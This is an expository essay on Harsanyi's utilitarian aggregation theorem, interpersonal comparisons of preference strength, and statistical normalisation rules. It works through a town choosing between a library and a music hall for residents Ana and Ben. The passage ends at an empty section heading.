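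This argument follows the two-person proof, using apples and strawberries, in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025). They trace the addition to the laws of probability. An expected utility is already a sum over possible outcomes. The Pareto condition turns it into a sum over people, because it treats a chance that two people gain together as equally good as a chance that they gain separately, provided each person's odds are the same.

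They also point out that Harsanyi's proof relied on an assumption he did not state until 1992, that any outcome for one person can occur alongside any outcome for another. The empty building serves the same purpose here. Other proofs don't need the assumption, but they require harder algebra and may leave the weights undetermined.

The two coin tosses also show that the Pareto condition is less trivial than Harsanyi thought. Ana and Ben win or lose together in the first, while exactly one of them wins in the second. Someone who dislikes inequality might prefer the first, although Ana and Ben are both indifferent. Greaves accepts that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the condition for lotteries. They could still accept it for outcomes that are certain, but the proof would then fail.

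### Three gaps in the result

D'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, identify three ways in which the theorem leaves the weights open. One is that it does not fix their sign. Harsanyi's 1955 derivation used only the first half of the Pareto condition, which concerns indifference, and he suggested the second half in a footnote. The first half alone allows a moral ranking by Ana's utility minus Ben's. This ranking puts the archive, at 10, above the library, at 9, although Ben prefers the library and Ana is indifferent. The first half also allows a weight of zero for Ben. The second half excludes both weightings because it requires Ben's preference to decide between the two when Ana is indifferent.

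Even so, several sets of weights may fit the same moral ranking. Suppose a third resident, Dana, has exactly the same utilities as Ana. Giving the two of them weights of 1 and 1 produces the same totals as 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives a similar example in which one person's utility is always twice the sum of two other people's. Giving those two people weights of 4 each and the first person −1 produces the same totals as giving the two −1 each and the first person 1.5. The full Pareto condition guarantees that some set of positive weights fits, but a set with negative weights may fit equally well.

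The weights are unique, apart from a common factor, if for each person there is a pair of lotteries on which that person alone has a preference. Ana and Ben meet this condition, because only Ana cares whether the town chooses the library or the office, and only Ben cares whether it chooses the library or the archive. Given a complete moral ranking, exactly one ratio of their weights fits it.

The third gap, which Sen emphasised, is that the weights depend on the utility functions we started with. A utilitarian wants everyone to have the same weight whatever their utilities are, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this. We can make the weights look equal by rescaling the utilities. If Ben's weight is 2.5 times Ana's, we can multiply his utilities by 2.5 and give both a weight of 1. The library and the hall then total 12.5 each. But this works for any positive weights, including those of a town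 that hardly cares about Ben. Mongin rejects it as an argument for utilitarianism, since nothing in the theorem's conditions justifies the rescaling.

Mongin narrows down the weights by asking how the moral ranking would change if people's utilities were different. Harsanyi's theorem takes a single "profile", meaning one utility function for each person. If Ben's tastes changed, the theorem would again yield a weighted sum, but the weights might be different. Mongin considers a rule that produces a moral ranking for every possible profile, and requires the ranking of any two options to depend only on people's utilities for those two. Together with Harsanyi's conditions, this requirement gives the same weights for every profile. If the rule is also anonymous, so that exchanging people's utility functions never changes the ranking, the weights must be equal. D'Aspremont and Mongin reach a similar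 result while keeping everyone's preferences fixed and varying only the numbers that represent them.

This still doesn't determine what the town should build. Anonymity makes the list (10, 1) as good as (1, 10), which is reasonable only if a unit of utility means the same for Ana as for Ben. With equal weights, the library has the higher total, but tripling Ben's utilities puts the hall ahead. So someone must choose the scales before anonymity can determine which to build.

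Mongin proves that, given the Pareto condition and his requirement about pairs of options, any rule that ignores such changes of scale makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. In the town, for example, if both weights are positive, stretching Ben's scale far enough makes the hall win, and shrinking it far enough makes the library win. Changes of scale therefore never affect the choice only if Ana or Ben has zero weight.

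### How one judgement fixes the ratio

Suppose a councillor accepts all of Harsanyi's conditions and judges the library and the music hall equally good. Then

10w(Ana) + w(Ben) = 5w(Ben)

and w(Ben)/w(Ana) = 2.5. This is the break-even ratio, and it comes from the councillor's judgement. The theorem only supplies the equation. A colleague who thinks the archive and the hall are equally good would get a ratio of 2, since 10w(Ana) = 5w(Ben), and would satisfy every condition just as well.

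A less definite judgement gives a range. Someone who thinks the hall better than the archive needs a ratio above 2, and someone who thinks the library better than the hall needs one below 2.5. A councillor who holds both opinions has narrowed the ratio to between 2 and 2.5 without thinking about weights.

In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, too, the weights come from comparisons of this kind. Suppose a shared building would give Ana and Ben each their best result, with the list (10, 5), and we want to know what chance of getting it, with an empty building otherwise, would be exactly as good as getting the archive for certain. If Ben's weight is 2.5 and Ana's is 1, the archive is worth 10 and the shared building 22.5, so the chance is 4/9. But we can't work out those weights from Ana's and Ben's choices, which show what risks each would take with their own prospects, not how to trade one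 person's prospects against the other's.

Once the councillor has made one such judgement, the theorem tightly constrains the others. If the library and the hall are equally good, the hall must be better than the archive, by 12.5 to 10, and the archive must be as good as an 80% chance of the hall with an empty building otherwise. A councillor who can't accept this has to revise the original judgement or give up one of the conditions. The councillor can therefore use the theorem to extend a confident judgement about an easy case to a harder one. But the theorem doesn't help if the councillor is unsure only about the choice between the library and the hall.

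Philosophers disagree about what the councillor has discovered. Harsanyi held that a moral person must act as if people's utilities were comparable, just as a rational person must act as if every hypothesis had a probability, even with too little evidence to work one out. John Broome goes further and holds that ethical judgements help to determine what amounts of good are. On his view, treating Ben's gain as equal to Ana's is part of what makes the two gains equal. Nebel thinks Broome is wrong and prefers to look for an independent way of comparing people. If Nebel is right, evidence about how much Ben cares could show that the councillor made a mistake.

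### Does the sum measure well-being?

Sen and Weymark accept the proof but deny that it supports adding up well-being. Suppose each VNM utility is the square root of an amount of well-being. The hall then gives Ben 25 units of well-being, the library 1 and the archive 0. His choices between lotteries don't change. Moving from the library to the hall still adds four times as much utility as moving from the archive to the library, but it adds 24 times as much well-being. Adding utilities now means adding square roots of well-being, as a prioritarian might, instead of well-being itself.

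Weymark adds that VNM utilities are only one way of representing a person's preferences. If we square everyone's utilities, the new numbers still rank the options and lotteries correctly, but a weighted sum of them no longer gives the moral ranking. He concludes that the weighted sum has no significance of its own, since it depends on an arbitrary choice of representation.

Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact meaning for Harsanyi to get wrong, and she compares it to the size of cubic parcels. Everybody can tell which of two parcels is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Someone who decides to measure parcels by volume makes the phrase precise without misusing it. On Greaves's account, Harsanyi did the same for well-being by adopting the VNM scale. She concedes that the theorem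 then supports only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Attempts to justify the scale through the theory of measurement did not persuade Weymark. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he grants that one proposal, from Broome and Mathias Risse, points to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. But he denies that it gives a compelling moral reason to use the VNM numbers.

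Sen objected that Harsanyi had no independent measure of individual utility for the sum to add up. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by supposing that there is one, and that a classical utilitarian ranks riskless outcomes by adding it. They also suppose that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of people's VNM utilities must then give the same ranking of riskless outcomes. If people's utilities can vary independently enough, the two rankings can match only if each person's VNM utility is a rescaling of the independent measure. The square root of the measure is not a rescaling of it, and adding square roots can change the ranking. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, two people with 5 units of well-being each tie with two people at 10 and 0 on the utilitarian's sum, but not when we add square roots.

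The reply works against a critic who accepts Harsanyi's conditions and objects only to his interpretation of the result, but Sen can still reject the conditions. Suppose Ben would rather have 5 units of well-being for certain than toss a coin for 12 or nothing. The average from the toss is 6, so a utilitarian who adds expected well-being would choose the toss for him, which violates the Pareto condition. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree that doubting the conditions is the more serious way to resist their argument.

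On a preference-satisfaction account, the objection becomes one about the strength of preferences. Ben's choices between lotteries reflect both how much he wants something and how he feels about risk, so it isn't obvious that we can infer the first from those choices. Mongin calls this perhaps the most vexing question his version of the theorem leaves open. He reports that the evidence is largely against VNM utilities matching the differences in preference that people reveal in other ways, and he thinks only a moral argument could link the two. A town that uses VNM utilities has therefore decided what counts as a stronger preference before it compares Ana with Ben.

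### Diamond's fair lottery

The economist Peter Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objects to the condition that the moral ranking satisfies the VNM axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate his point with two patients who need the same kidney. The patients would benefit equally and have waited equally long, so giving it to one is no better than giving it to the other. Yet many people think drawing lots is better than just giving the kidney to one of them.

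Harsanyi's conditions rule this out. Suppose the ratio is 2.5, so that the library and the hall are equally good. A coin toss between them has the list (5, 3) and is worth 5 + 2.5 × 3 = 12.5, exactly as much as either building for certain. This result follows from the VNM axiom of independence, which says that replacing one prize in a lottery with another that is at least as good can't make the lottery worse. Replacing the hall with the library in the coin toss gives the library for certain, so the library for certain can't be worse than the toss. Diamond thinks that it is worse, because the toss gives Ben a fair chance.

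Someone who rejects independence can keep most of the proof. Their ranking can still depend only on the list of utilities, but it could place (5, 3) above both (10, 1) and (0, 5), which no weighted sum can do. A rule that multiplies utilities conflicts with independence in the same way.

Broome replies that the outcomes should be described more fully. Losing a fair toss is different from never having had a chance, so the hall chosen by a toss and the hall imposed by the town are different outcomes. Suppose Ana's utility for the hall is 1 if she lost a fair toss and 0 if the town imposed it. The toss is then worth ½ × 12.5 + ½ × 13.5 = 13, which is more than 12.5, so a weighted sum can still favor the toss.

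This is convincing if Ana minds how the town decides. If she cares only about what ends up in the building, her utility for the hall is 0 either way, and fairness adds to nobody's utility. Counting it as a benefit anyway would violate the Pareto condition. The proof also assumes that outcomes can be freely recombined, but the town can't guarantee that Ana will have lost a fair draw. And if we may redescribe outcomes whenever the independence axiom has an unwelcome implication, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

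Bradley and Stefánsson explore another way to respect Diamond's judgement, which is to drop expected utility theory for individuals as well. An even chance of a kidney might be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. If Ana valued an even chance of the library at 6 instead of 5, the toss would be worth 6 + 7.5 = 13.5, and a town that added up the value of people's chances would prefer it. Bradley and Stefánsson find that the most popular alternatives to expected utility theory can accommodate Diamond's judgement only with rather contrived assumptions. Their own theory does better because it allows people to value chances in themselves. But the town would need a new way to measure Ana's and Ben's utilities, since the numbers in its table are based on the assumption that a lottery is worth only the average of its prizes.

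## Comparing the strength of different people's preferences

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the ratio of Ben's weight to Ana's, so we might look for evidence of how much each of them cares. If the town opens the music hall instead of the library, Ana loses 10 units on her scale and Ben gains 4 on his. Suppose Ana and Ben matter equally, so that the weights only convert between their scales. The hall is then better exactly when Ben's preference between the two buildings is stronger than Ana's. Their preferences are equally strong at the break-even ratio of 2.5, because Ben's 4 units are then worth Ana's 10.

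### Robbins's challenge

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) denied that anyone could establish whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. But suppose they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Checking A's and B's bloodstreams, Robbins wrote, "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction." Asking them won't help either, since each may claim to have more, and neither can look into the other's mind.

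Robbins was attacking a popular argument for redistribution. Its proponents reasoned that the more income people have, the less they value an extra pound, so a pound means less to the rich than to the poor, and moving it from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins replied that a conclusion comparing two people does not follow from a premise about one person at different incomes. He accepted that we make such comparisons every day, and that it is convenient to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he thought that treating them as equal was only a convention. He argued that if a visitor from another civilisation told us that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as a lower caste did, we could call the claim hateful but could not show that it was false.

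It matters whether we can't know the answer or there isn't one. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, calls a comparison "underdetermined" when the evidence fits several answers, and "indeterminate" when, in addition, no fact makes one of them correct. If there is an unknown fact about how Ana's and Ben's preferences compare, the town can assign probabilities to different ratios, as it would to next year's rainfall. If there is no such fact, there is no correct ratio to assign probabilities to, and the town has to decide which ratios to use.

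List argues that comparisons are possible even if they are indeterminate. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either translation can fit everything the speaker does if the linguist adjusts the rest of the translation. People still translate, because they choose the simpler scheme. Similarly, we can assume that people who behave alike feel alike unless we have evidence that they don't. Harsanyi called unobservable differences between such people a gratuitous hypothesis. The philosopher Donald Davidson objected that science gives us no reason to assume sameness either. I think Harsanyi has the stronger argument, at least against the visitor, whose tenfold difference doesn't show in anything his caste says or does.

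However, List's argument is about utility that people feel, and on the standard preference view a preference can be satisfied without anybody feeling anything. Rossi, in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, notes that we have to choose what to compare before asking whether we can compare it. Here we are comparing the strength of preferences, but most of the methods below measure something else that may not correlate with it.

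### Imagining being someone else

Hare's method of moral judgement suggests one way to compare the strength of preferences. A councillor imagines being Ana without the library, with Ana's tastes, and then being Ben without the hall, with Ben's tastes, and asks which would be worse. This turns a comparison between two people into a comparison within one mind, which is much easier to understand. But a councillor who loves books may find Ana's disappointment easier to picture. Daniel Hausman (1995) argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that even perfect imagination would not be enough. After taking on each set of preferences, the councillor would still need a common measure of how well the world satisfies them. We know roughly how upbringing shapes what people want, but we have no evidence for laws that connect their wants to such a measure.

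Harsanyi made the exercise more definite by imagining an impartial observer who chooses between options while facing an equal chance of being each member of society. Weymark explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* that the observer imagines having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer's choices satisfy the VNM axioms, those choices can be represented by utilities for being Ana or Ben under each option, all on one scale. Here are two possible observers, one bookish and one musical.

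| Position | Bookish observer | Musical observer |
|---|---|---|
| Being Ana with the library | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Being Ana with the hall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Being Ben with the library | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Being Ben with the hall | 0.8 | 0.9 |

For the bookish observer, the library has an expected utility of 0.75 and the hall 0.65. Ana's 10 units cover a gap of 0.4, or 0.04 each, and Ben's 4 units cover a gap of 0.2, or 0.05 each, so the ratio is 1.25. The musical observer prefers the hall, by 0.7 to 0.6, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 7.5. (Rawls, as Greaves notes, thought that someone choosing in such ignorance would look only at the worst position under each option. That is a dispute about risk, and it wouldn't make the two observers' scales agree.)

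Harsanyi believed that the observers would all rank the positions in the same order if we described each one fully enough. He thought that people are fundamentally alike, and that their tastes differ only because their genes and histories do. So the description of being Ben should include his love of music and whatever caused it.

Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejects this claim, arguing that it confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain the mistake using Broome's example of Olga, who values understanding above earnings, and Neil, who does the opposite. Even if we add to the description of a banker's life a love of money and the upbringing that produced it, Olga may still think little of that life, because her own upbringing still shapes her preferences. This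 objection seems decisive to me, so the ratio depends on who the observer is.

### Preferences about being other people

Extended preferences are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Adler (2014), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, uses them to compare well-being across people, without relying on Harsanyi's claim that everyone has the same ones. Greaves and Lederman agree that such preferences make sense. Someone can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus even though nobody can choose between the two, just as a sick person can prefer to be well when no choice would bring that about.

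The difficulty is combining extended preferences that conflict. Adler has proposed that one life is at least as good as another if and only if everybody's extended preferences rank it at least as high. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, object that a life with more education would then not count as better if even one person thought education made a life worse. In any sizable country, almost no two lives would be comparable. Yet Queen Victoria was surely better off than an average Roman slave, and by more than an extra scoop of ice cream benefits a child. Greaves and Lederman prove that any other rule has the same defect if it meets some fairly weak conditions. One of these is that the comparison of two lives depends only on how people rank those two, and they recommend giving it up.

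Extended preferences can also conflict with what people want for themselves. Suppose Olga and Neil would each rather live in the city than in the country. Everybody, including the two of them, would rather be Olga in the country than Neil in the city, and would rather be Neil in the country than Olga in the city. If we respect Olga's and Neil's own preferences as well as the unanimous ones, the ranking is circular, because Olga in the city is better off than Olga in the country, who is better off than Neil in the city, who is better off than Neil in the country, who is better off than Olga in the city.

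We could prevent this by requiring everybody's preferences about being Neil to match Neil's own. But Olga might respect Neil's values so little that, if she had to be him, she would want them frustrated. Greaves and Lederman consider requiring rational people's extended preferences to follow the facts about who is better off. If rational people can still disagree, most lives are again incomparable. If they can't, the account is circular, because those facts were supposed to come from rational preferences. Greaves and Lederman conclude that a preference theorist should look for a different approach.

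### What people will give up

Economists often measure the strength of a preference by how much a person would pay to satisfy it. Paying involves a real sacrifice, but this method measures how much people want something relative to how much they want money.

Suppose Ana's preference for the library and Ben's for the hall are equally strong, so the true ratio is 2.5 and the two buildings tie. Ana has $10,000 and Ben has $20,000. Their satisfaction from money is the same logarithmic function of wealth, so losing 1% of their wealth reduces their satisfaction by the same amount. If each would give up 1% to get their way, Ana will pay $100 and Ben $200, which makes Ben's preference look twice as strong only because he is richer. Ana pays $10 for each of her 10 units and Ben pays $50 for each of his 4, so the apparent ratio is 5 and the hall wins easily.

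The town could correct for this by comparing shares of wealth instead of dollars. But that assumes that giving up 1% of their wealth hurts Ana and Ben equally, which is the sort of comparison Robbins said nobody could test. Comparing uncorrected dollars also requires an assumption of this kind. Greaves and Lederman point out that economists who approve a policy whenever the winners could compensate the losers are in effect assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody, however rich.

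Other sacrifices have similar drawbacks as measures of preference strength. The town could see how long Ana and Ben would queue to vote on the building, but giving up an hour is harder for someone with two jobs than for someone who has retired, even though both have 24 hours in a day.

### Noticeable steps and bodily signs

In the nineteenth century, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest difference a person can notice, and treating these units as equal for everyone. Yew-Kwang Ng later defended a similar idea, and he argues more generally that economists went too far in avoiding subjective concepts and comparisons between people (Ng 1997).

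To apply the proposal to preferences, the town would count how many just-noticeable steps each resident can distinguish between the library and the hall. If Ana can distinguish 20 steps and Ben 24, Ben's preference counts as stronger. But this may measure how finely people discriminate instead of how much they care. A wine taster may notice thirty grades of claret and not much mind which one is served, while someone in terrible pain may notice only three levels of pain. The count may also conflict with a person's choices between lotteries. Measured by Ben's lottery choices, the gap between the library and the hall is four times the gap between the archive and the library, but it may not contain four times as many noticeable differences.

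List considers bodily signs that seem more objective, such as facial expressions, heartbeat, neural activity and how spontaneously a person chooses when forced to pick one of two options. He shows that these signs would let us compare units of utility between people if they tracked each person's preferences and everybody converted utility into the signs in the same way. Without the second assumption, the signs don't settle the comparison, because we could multiply Ben's utilities by ten, suppose that he shows a tenth as much for each unit, and expect the same signs. If Ben picks the hall in one second and Ana takes two to pick the library, he may care more, or he may just be hasty.

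The town could test whether Ben is hasty by timing him and Ana on another choice that matters equally to both, but to find such a choice it would already need a comparison it trusts. List suggests that we can choose this comparison on moral grounds, for example by stipulating that going from severe deprivation to having plenty is an equal gain for everyone. We can then use each person's choices between lotteries to measure their other preferences against that gain. If Ana would run at most a 1% risk of deprivation to get her way about the building, and Ben at most 0.8%, Ana's preference is stronger and the ratio is 2. This looks to me like the most useful of the methods here, because everyone can see its assumption and argue about it.

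### Hausman's argument

Hausman's larger aim is to show that well-being can't consist in satisfying preferences. Weintraub, in a critical note with the same title as Hausman's article, sets out Hausman's argument in three premises. The first is that the only way to compare people's preferences is the "zero-one rule", which gives everyone's top-ranked outcome the value 1 and bottom-ranked outcome the value 0. The second is that this rule is unfair. The third is that a conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

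Hausman supports the first premise by taking literally the economists' slogan that utility only represents preference. On this reading, a person's utility is just a position in that person's own ranking. If Ana and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so their levels of satisfaction are equal. If both are at the top, all their preferences are satisfied, so their levels are again equal. Between the top and the bottom, an ordering gives no distances to compare. Von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities do give distances, but they allow comparisons between people only if the scale has a top and a bottom.

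The scale must also cover everything a person has conceived of, not just the available options. Suppose Ana's scale runs for 1,000 units from her worst conceivable outcome to her best, and Ben's for 200. On the zero-one rule, Ana's preference for the library counts for 10/1,000 and Ben's preference for the hall counts for 4/200, so the hall wins. Now suppose that Ben reads a novel and conceives of a far more blissful life, which stretches his scale to 600 units. His preference now counts for only 4/600, so the library wins, although he wants the hall as much as ever. Hausman admits that his rule leaves people who are good at imagining bliss worse off, but he blames this on the preference view.

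Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail, and that his third premise, if true, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* denies that this is the only available rule, since people's scales can also be matched by variance or other statistics. Hausman could answer that such rules are stipulations, whereas his follows from what preference satisfaction is.

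This conclusion follows only if a preference is nothing more than a place in a ranking. Greaves and Lederman suggest that strength of preference might be a basic fact, comparable between people. We say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If that is literally true, two people at the bottom of their rankings can be frustrated to different degrees, and the zero-one rule loses its support. They concede that hardly anyone has developed this idea. The town would also have no agreed way to measure these differences in strength, even if they are real.

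### Very different minds

Most of these methods depend on the people being similar. Ana and Ben have the same kind of nervous system and learned to talk about their feelings in the same way, so we can reasonably assume that similar signs indicate preferences of similar strength. There is little reason to assume this for a person and a mouse. A mouse can't bid or queue, its heart beats fast even at rest, and a councillor who tries to imagine being one will probably imagine how a human would feel in its place.

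The share of a creature's attention that a desire takes up doesn't show how strong the desire is compared with another creature's. A hungry mouse may think only of food, but that doesn't tell us whether its hunger is as strong as a starving person's. The zero-one rule gives a definite answer by treating the range from worst state to best as equal for both. An online commenter on Hausman's argument objects that moving a bacterium from its worst state to its best would then be as good as doing the same for a human being. Another commenter replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally. The objection still applies to mice, however, which are much harder to exclude.

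### When a range is good enough

Some comparisons are clear despite these problems. Greaves and Lederman describe a man who gives $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. They take it as obvious that he loses far less than the child can expect to gain. Hausman would say that everyday judgements like this one may not be about preferences. But comparing preferences gives the same result, since the child and the child's parents presumably want protection from a deadly disease much more than the man wants the sandwich he could have bought with the $5.

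A biased measure can also support a firm conclusion if we know the direction of the bias. If Ana has half as much money as Ben and still outbids him, her preference is probably stronger. If we are comparing large groups, such as a thousand residents who want the library and a thousand who want the hall, differences in how individuals express the strength of their preferences in words or bids should largely cancel out, unless one group tends to exaggerate more than the other.

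The town will rarely be able to defend a single figure when comparing just two people. Suppose it finds both the bookish and the musical observer reasonable, and its other evidence falls between their estimates, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.25 to 7.5. The town can then rank the archive above the office, because the office is better only if the ratio exceeds 10, but it can't choose between the library and the hall, because their ranking changes at 2.5, which lies inside the range. More evidence might narrow the range, but more of the same readings won't resolve disagreements that come from the methods' different assumptions.

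## Setting weights by a rule of equal influence

If the evidence leaves the ratio of Ben's weight to Ana's anywhere between 1.25 and 7.5, the town can stop looking for the true ratio and adopt a rule that gives each resident equal influence over the choice. One such rule is a normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities so that some statistic of them is the same for everyone. Hausman's zero-one rule, for example, equalises the distance between the utilities of each person's best and worst options.

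Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that people may adopt such a rule for different reasons. One councillor might think that the distance from Ana's best option to her worst really is as great as the distance from Ben's best to his worst. Another might accept that Ben's preferences are stronger but scale them down because it seems unfair for him to get his way just by wanting things more. A third might think that there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, but that the town still needs a fair way to decide. In the formula wᵢ = mᵢcᵢ, the first councillor uses the rule to find the conversion, c, and the second uses it to adjust the importance, m. The third uses it to set w directly, without dividing it into m and c.

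Which objections matter depends on whether the weights are meant to measure how strongly people feel or to make a procedure fair. If removing an unwanted option from the list changes Ben's weight, the weight can't measure how strongly he feels, but it might still be part of a fair procedure.

### Six rules and two answers

Each of the six rules below divides a person's utilities by a measure of how spread out they are. The variance rule, for example, uses the standard deviation. Ben's utilities of 1, 0, 5 and 1 have a mean of 1.75. Their average squared distance from the mean is 3.69, so their standard deviation is the square root of 3.69, or 1.92. Ana's utilities are all 5 away from their mean, so her standard deviation is 5. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation has the same effect as giving Ben 5/1.92 = 2.60 times Ana's weight.

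| What the rule makes equal | Ana's figure | Ben's figure | Ben's weight if Ana's is 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option minus the mean | 5 | 3.25 | 1.54 | Library |
| Range: best option minus worst | 10 | 5 | 2.00 | Library |
| Variance (figures are standard deviations) | 5 | 1.92 | 2.60 | Music hall |
| Mean absolute difference between two options | 6.67 | 2.5 | 2.67 | Music hall |
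| Mean minus the worst option | 5 | 1.75 | 2.86 | Music hall |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 5 | 1.25 | 4.00 | Music hall |

These rules solve the problem of arbitrary units. If we triple Ben's utilities, his figure in every row triples, his weight falls to a third, and the choice stays the same. But the rules lead to different choices. The break-even ratio is 2.5, so the first two lead to the library and the other four lead to the hall.

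In 1970 Sen doubted that the range rule is especially fair to people, since we could equalise the distance from the worst option to the mean instead. The philosopher Ted Lockhart later proposed a version of the rule for people unsure which moral theory is true. Andrew Sepielli replied that this version is arbitrary, and asked why we should not equalise the distance from the mean to the best option. Neither Sen nor Sepielli recommended his alternative. In the town, these alternatives give Ben weights of 2.86 and 1.54, on either side of the break-even ratio, so the town needs a reason to prefer one statistic to another.

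### Options that nobody would choose

Normalisation rules avoid the dictatorship in Mongin's theorem by letting the ranking of two options depend on people's utilities for other options. This dependence can have strange effects.

Suppose the town deletes the archive and the office from its list. Nobody prefers either of them to the library, so this should make no difference. But Ana's remaining utilities are 10 and 0, and Ben's are 1 and 5. With only two options, every statistic in the table is proportional to the gap between a person's two utilities, so every rule gives Ben a weight of 10/4 = 2.5 and the library ties with the hall. With more residents, a choice between two options becomes a majority vote in which someone who hardly cares counts as much as someone who cares a great deal.

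Deleting only the office is worse for Ben. Under the variance rule, his weight falls from 2.60 to 2.18, so the town opens the library instead of the hall, even though nobody wanted the office.

The result can also depend on how the town describes its options. Suppose the clerk lists the music hall twice, once with red seats and once with blue, and neither Ana nor Ben cares about the colour. The extra listing lowers Ben's weight under the variance rule to 2.27, and the hall loses as a result. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) solves this problem by giving each option a size, called a measure. If each of the four uses has a size of 1/4, the two versions of the hall get 1/8 each and Ben's weight returns to 2.60. The range rule doesn't need this adjustment, because listing an option twice doesn't change the highest or lowest utility.

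### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the choice of statistic need not be arbitrary. They start from a principle of equal say. If a person finds several moral theories equally credible, those theories should have equal influence over what the person does.

They first use this principle to reject the alternatives that Sen and Sepielli mentioned. Ben likes one option much more than the rest. Suppose another resident's utilities are his turned upside down: 4 for the library, 5 for the archive, 0 for the hall and 4 for the office. It is hard to see why either should have more say. But equalising the distance from the mean to the best gives Ben a weight of 1.54 and his opposite 2.86, and equalising the distance from the worst to the mean swaps these weights. The other four rules treat them alike.

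In their example against the range rule, a murderer is at Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying. She has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory is only one in a hundred million. A theory that sorts almost every act into "permitted" and "forbidden" uses its full range in almost every choice where it ranks one option above another, while the utilitarian theory hardly ever does. Ana is a little like the strict theory because all her utilities are at one extreme or the other, which is why Ben does better against her under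 the variance rule than under the range rule.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two formal arguments. The first treats a person's utilities as the coordinates of a point. Somebody indifferent between all the options has equal coordinates and no influence, so we can measure a person's influence by the distance from their point to the nearest point of indifference. For Ana this is the distance from (10, 10, 0, 0) to (5, 5, 5, 5), which is 10, and for Ben it is 3.84. The ratio is 2.60, the same as the ratio of their standard deviations, because this distance is always proportional to the standard deviation. The argument depends on using ordinary straight-line distance, which they concede is not obviously the right choice. If we instead add up the gaps between the two points' coordinates, we get the median rule, and if we take only the largest gap, we get the range rule.

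The second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election when we know nothing about how others will vote. If we give Ben a tiny amount of extra weight, the chance that this reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the gap between his utilities for them. Equalising this chance across people gives the rule based on the mean absolute difference. But Ben also cares how much he gains when his extra weight changes the result, and that gain is proportional to the same gap. His expected gain is the chance multiplied by the gain, so it is proportional to the square of the gap. Averaged over all pairs of options, this square is proportional to the variance, so equalising expected gain means equalising variance. This seems the better notion of influence, because being decisive is worth little to someone who barely cares which option wins.

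### One choice at a time or all choices together

So far the town has normalised preferences over only the options in front of it. This "narrow" normalisation can lead to cycles. Suppose one resident ranks three options C, B, A, a second ranks them A, C, B, and a third ranks them B, A, C. If the town faces only A and B, every rule turns the choice into a majority vote, and B wins. In the same way, C beats B, and A beats C. The cycle is possible because the weights change with every new choice. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't produce one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow rule has this defect. They add that narrow rules give everyone the same influence over each decision, so they can't account for the fact that some decisions matter more to one party than other decisions do.

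"Broad" normalisation uses one set of weights for all the choices that might arise, so Ben can have a lot at stake in the town's choice of building and very little in its choice of street lamps. However, we need to decide how much each possible option contributes to the statistic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's priors, the probabilities it would assign before having any evidence. A town has no obvious priors of this kind, so it would have to choose a probability for every option to get the one weight it lacked, and different probabilities give different weights. If the music hall has a probability of 10% and the other three uses have 30% each, the variance rule gives Ben a weight of 3.56. If the hall has 40% and the others 20% each, it gives him 2.27.

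MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow normalisation, although two of them co-wrote the article that favours the broad kind. They argue that hardly anyone could say where an option stands among all conceivable options. The inconsistency between choices doesn't worry them much, because they use normalisation only for theories that can't be compared at all, so the changing weights never contradict a fact. A councillor who thinks the weights measure how strongly Ana and Ben feel can't use this defence.

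### Relative utilitarianism and its axioms

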